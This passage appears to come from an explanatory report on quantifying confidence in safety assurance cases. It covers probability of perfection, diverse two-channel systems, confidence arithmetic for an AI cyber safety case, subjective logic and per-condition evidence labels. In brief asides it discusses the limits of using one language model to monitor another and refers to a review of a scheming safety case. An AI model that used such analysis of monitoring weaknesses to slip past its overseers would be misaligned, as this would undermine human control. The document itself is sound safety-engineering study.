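Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, observed that people who approve life-critical software usually see an extra proof or review as raising the chance that the program is free of dangerous defects, rather than as lowering its failure rate. The *probability of perfection* is the probability that a program handles every possible input correctly according to its specification. A proof is evidence for perfection, and the remaining doubt is about whether the proof or its assumptions contain mistakes.

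Write *P* for the probability of perfection and θ for the failure probability per use if the program does have faults. The chance of getting through *T* uses without a failure is

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − θ)ᵀ.

The second term shrinks with every use, but *P* does not, so belief in perfection matters most for systems that people use a great many times. Bertolino and Strigini gave three examples of lifetime use. The following table sets θ at one in ten million:

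| System | Uses | Chance of no failure if it surely has faults | The same if it is 90% likely to be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 99.9994% | 99.99994% |
| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | 70% | 97% |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | Practically zero | 90% |

Bertolino and Strigini thought a program could plausibly have a 90% chance of being fault-free if it does something very simple in a few thoroughly checked lines, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, or if the claim covers only one kind of misbehaviour and a formal proof excludes it. In principle, one could estimate this probability by counting how many similar programs turned out to have no faults, but they noted that nobody was collecting the figures. The study of three verified server prototypes found no faults in their protocols,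 but the sample is tiny. With the uniform prior described earlier, three successes out of three suggest an 80% chance that a fourth verified protocol is fault-free, if the researchers missed no faults.

A high probability of perfection says nothing about how bad the system is if it does have a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test could have revealed it. The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other. The chance of failure on the next use is

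(1 − *P*) × θ,

which is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X|A) set to zero. Proof raises *P*, and tests supply evidence about θ, the term that they found hardest to estimate.

In the opening example, the system failed with probability 1% if the proof's assumptions were false. Suppose that, before testing, the assessor treats every failure probability in that case as equally likely. Then 10,000 test runs without a failure reduce the 1% to about one in 10,000, and the total failure probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷. This estimate is conservative because it ignores that such runs also make the assumptions more likely to hold.

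But the tests must be able to reveal the failure in question. If the proof and the program that judges the test results share the same mistaken specification, a million clean runs give no protection against the mistake. Clean tests also do little to show that a program is perfect if its likely faults would rarely cause a failure. If the probability of perfection is 90% before testing and a faulty program would fail once in a thousand runs, 5,000 clean runs raise that probability to 99.93%. If a faulty program would fail only once in a million runs, the probability stays just above 90%.

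### One tested system and one simple one

Engineers can also apply tests to one part of a system and proof to another. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems with two channels, or components, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is an ordinary, complicated program with a known failure probability. Channel B is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may well be perfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo summarise the result in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*: the system's failure probability is at most A's failure probability times the probability that B is not perfect.

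The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it has a fault. So

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = P(A fails) × P(B has a fault).

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. The failure probabilities of two fallible programs can't simply be multiplied, because such programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. If A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a demand and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the system has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of failing on that demand.

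In the warehouse robot, the trained network is channel A and the verified code that limits the robot's speed is channel B. With the same figures, the robot exceeds its speed limit at most once in ten million commands. If an attacker takes control of the network and makes every command excessive, the first factor becomes 1. The remaining bound of one in a thousand is still useful and rests on the proof alone.

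Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, stress that this product works only when B is simple enough that it could be perfect. They went on to study a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but almost never fails. A language model monitoring another meets neither condition, so developers still cannot simply multiply the two models' error rates.

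Even with a simple channel B, assessors may be unsure of A's failure probability and B's chance of a fault for the same reason. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the designers understood the requirement, in which case A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault. If they misunderstood it, A fails once in 10 demands and B certainly has a fault. The two averages are then about 0.0011 for A and 0.011 for B, and multiplying them gives 0.000012. The correct average of the product is about 0.001, more than 80 times as high, because the misunderstanding affects both channels at once. Much of the remaining risk in a well-designed system may come from such shared mistakes, which would not appear in either channel's record.

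### Adding up a safety case

Most claims about advanced AI rest on longer chains of evidence and judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in one small piece of the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim is that if somebody uses the model for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer will detect this and take the model offline within seven days. Three steps support it, each with its own evidence and a side claim about that evidence. Another side claim joins the steps, which makes seven parts. The researchers chose the following percentages purely for illustration:

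| Step | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side claim | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% | 60% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% | 20% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% | 50% |
| Side claim joining the steps | | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Whole claim | | | 17% | 150% |

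The *product* method multiplies all seven confidences, assuming that the parts are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the method gives zero confidence. It is more pessimistic than the product method because it allows for any dependence between the parts. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, confidence in the whole could be as high as 60%, the confidence in the weakest part. Without knowing how the parts depend on each other, the seven judgements are therefore consistent with any overall confidence from 0 to 60%.

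Barrett and colleagues then asked how good each part would have to be for 95% confidence in the whole:

- By the product method, *c*⁷ = 0.95, so *c* = 99.27%.
- By the sum of doubts, 7(1 − *c*) = 0.05, so *c* = 99.29%.

The two methods give nearly the same result when doubts are small, and both require about 99.3% confidence in every part. A case with a hundred such parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely hard to achieve for claims that depend on how people will behave, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

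Language models played a panel of experts who estimate probabilities, which was meant to make the judgements more repeatable. Others can repeat this procedure and read the reasoning. But models trained on similar text may agree on a wrong figure, so repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy.

The arithmetic can also give a more thorough case a lower score. Splitting a vague step into several carefully justified ones adds parts to the case, and each part brings some doubt. Barrett and colleagues mention that assessors may adjust the result by hand to compensate, which brings back the subjectivity that the calculation was meant to reduce.

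### Arguments that back each other up

The calculation changes when either of two arguments would be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby had introduced the product and the sum of doubts to their own method, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose the formula according to why a claim has several subclaims. They keep the two earlier formulas for chains in which every step has to succeed, as in the seven-day shutdown.

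When two arguments support the same claim in different ways, their doubts are multiplied rather than their confidences. Suppose testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code makes them 90% confident of the same thing. The doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong only 0.5% of the time, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying the confidences would give 85.5%, which is lower than the confidence from either argument alone.

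Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the combined 99.5% by the confidence that the arguments are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. This looks too harsh. If only independence is in doubt, the 95% from testing still holds when independence fails, and Ord and colleagues' formula gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The case for independence still deserves scrutiny, especially when the arguments are weak. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, but without that assumption the combined figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

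They use a weighted average for subclaims that cover separate hazards. If 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the overall confidence is 90.5%. The same confidences can therefore give very different totals depending on the formula, and choosing the formula is a judgement about the argument.

### Whether such numbers deserve trust

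For NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They looked for a case in which each method gave an implausible answer, and found one for nine of the twelve. The lack of such a case for the other three is not evidence that those methods are better, because two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the example for the third gave them no suitable starting point.

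In many of the counterexamples, the calculation hid missing or unfavourable evidence. For example, one of the methods uses a weighted average, much like a plain average over hazards. If engineers have dealt completely with 20 of 21 hazards and done nothing about the last, the plain average is 95%, even though the system has a known, uncontrolled danger. Other counterexamples depended on how engineers had divided up the hazards. If they had grouped the 20 solved hazards into four broader ones, the average would be 80% with the same evidence.

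Graydon and Holloway also found hardly any evidence that the methods work. Most proposals included one example with a plausible result. One team had tested its method on 31 master's students, whose ratings differed from the method's predictions by roughly one step on a five-step scale, but it had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. Another team asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and the rest were neutral, but their opinions don't show that the method is accurate. Nobody had compared calculated confidence with how often claims later proved true. Until somebody does, a figure of 95% from such a method has no track record behind it, as a weather forecaster's 95% does.

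Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these counterexamples. They calculate a number only after checking that the argument is logically sound and that no serious doubt remains unanswered, so a case with an untreated hazard should fail before the calculation. This is a good defence of the whole procedure, but it relies on the check rather than the calculation. If somebody skipped the check and gave each hazard equal weight, their weighted average would still give 95% for the 21 hazards.

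They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. As an example of misleading numbers, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers gave more weight to risk figures that were far too low than to their engineers' specific worries about seals in cold weather. They conclude that numbers help people compare arguments and find weak points, but that the main test of a case remains its logic. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier advised using such numbers mainly for less critical systems. On that advice, the method offers least for the most dangerous AI models.

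Safety engineers have also complained that these calculations take too much work. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the effort for three methods, including their own, called Certus. For a case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average of six published ones, they obtained:

| Method | Decisions in the worst case | Decisions on average | Hours on average |
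|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Diemert and Weber assumed that judging each piece of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds. At that rate the work takes one to three days, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Judging the evidence accounts for about 11 of the 13 hours with Certus, so if each of the 132 pieces took a working day instead, the job would take about half a year. The review of DeepMind's scheming case took four person-months, which suggests that the longer time is more realistic for AI. Most of that effort would go into understanding the evidence, which a reviewer has to do with or without a calculation.

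### Keeping ignorance visible

Part of the trouble with a single percentage is that 50% can mean strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, keep these apart with *subjective logic*. Each claim gets three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, the usual rule gives

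belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations for a claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A manager who saw "50%" in both cases would not know that further tests are far more useful in the first.

Their proposal is *compositional* in that it assigns a rule to every kind of link in the argument, so anyone can work out confidence in a claim from the parts directly below it and update the total when one part changes. Each link also has its own slight uncertainty in their worked example, so complete confidence in all three pieces of evidence yields a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim. With more realistic evidence, the result is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

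One claim in the example has no evidence, but this does not lower the result. That is correct if the claim was only meant as extra support for something already established. If it was meant to cover a separate danger, the result would not show the gap, much as in Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. So an assessor still has to know what each part of the argument is for. Herd and colleagues also concede that several of their rules require independent evidence, and that real evidence is often not independent, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. They illustrated the method with assumed inputs and did not test whether its results predict anything.

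### Labels in place of a score

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026) divides an engineering project into small units of work and records, for each one, whether AI may take part and what conditions the result must meet to be acceptable. It replaces a single score with a label for each condition: proved, measured, authorised by a responsible person or body, or judged by engineers from evidence such as reviews and past use.

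For the warehouse robot, the labels might look like this:

| Condition | Label |
|---|---|
| The speed-limiting code never passes on a command above 1 metre per second | Proved |
| People in this warehouse move at no more than 2 metres per second | Measured |
| The requirement "never touch anyone while moving" is the right one to enforce | Authorised |
| The processor and brakes behave as the model describes | Judged |

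Tan calls a condition "discharged" only if it has been proved. The others are "satisfied with stated evidence", so that readers don't mistake a signature or a successful test for a proof. A unit is ready for use only when every condition has adequate evidence of a suitable kind. A strong proof for one condition cannot make up for a missing measurement for another, a protection that an average over 21 hazards lacks.

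The labels don't form a ranking. Tan points out that a guarantee based on proof about a narrow requirement is not stronger than a statistical guarantee about a broad one. An authorisation shows who took responsibility for a decision but not whether the decision was right. The framework is therefore hard to use for a regulator whose rules set a numerical ceiling, though it could still show where a number came from. In the opening example, the 10⁻⁹ is proved and tests might support the 1%, but the 99.9% confidence in the assumptions is probably somebody's judgement, and the total of 10⁻⁵ depends directly on that judgement.

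Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI system wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but some lacked evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. The plan had made that evidence a requirement in advance, so under the framework those results did not pass and were referred to an engineer. Tan does not claim that the wing part is safe or that the whole workflow is dependable. Nobody has yet reported using the four labels to decide whether to release a frontier model.
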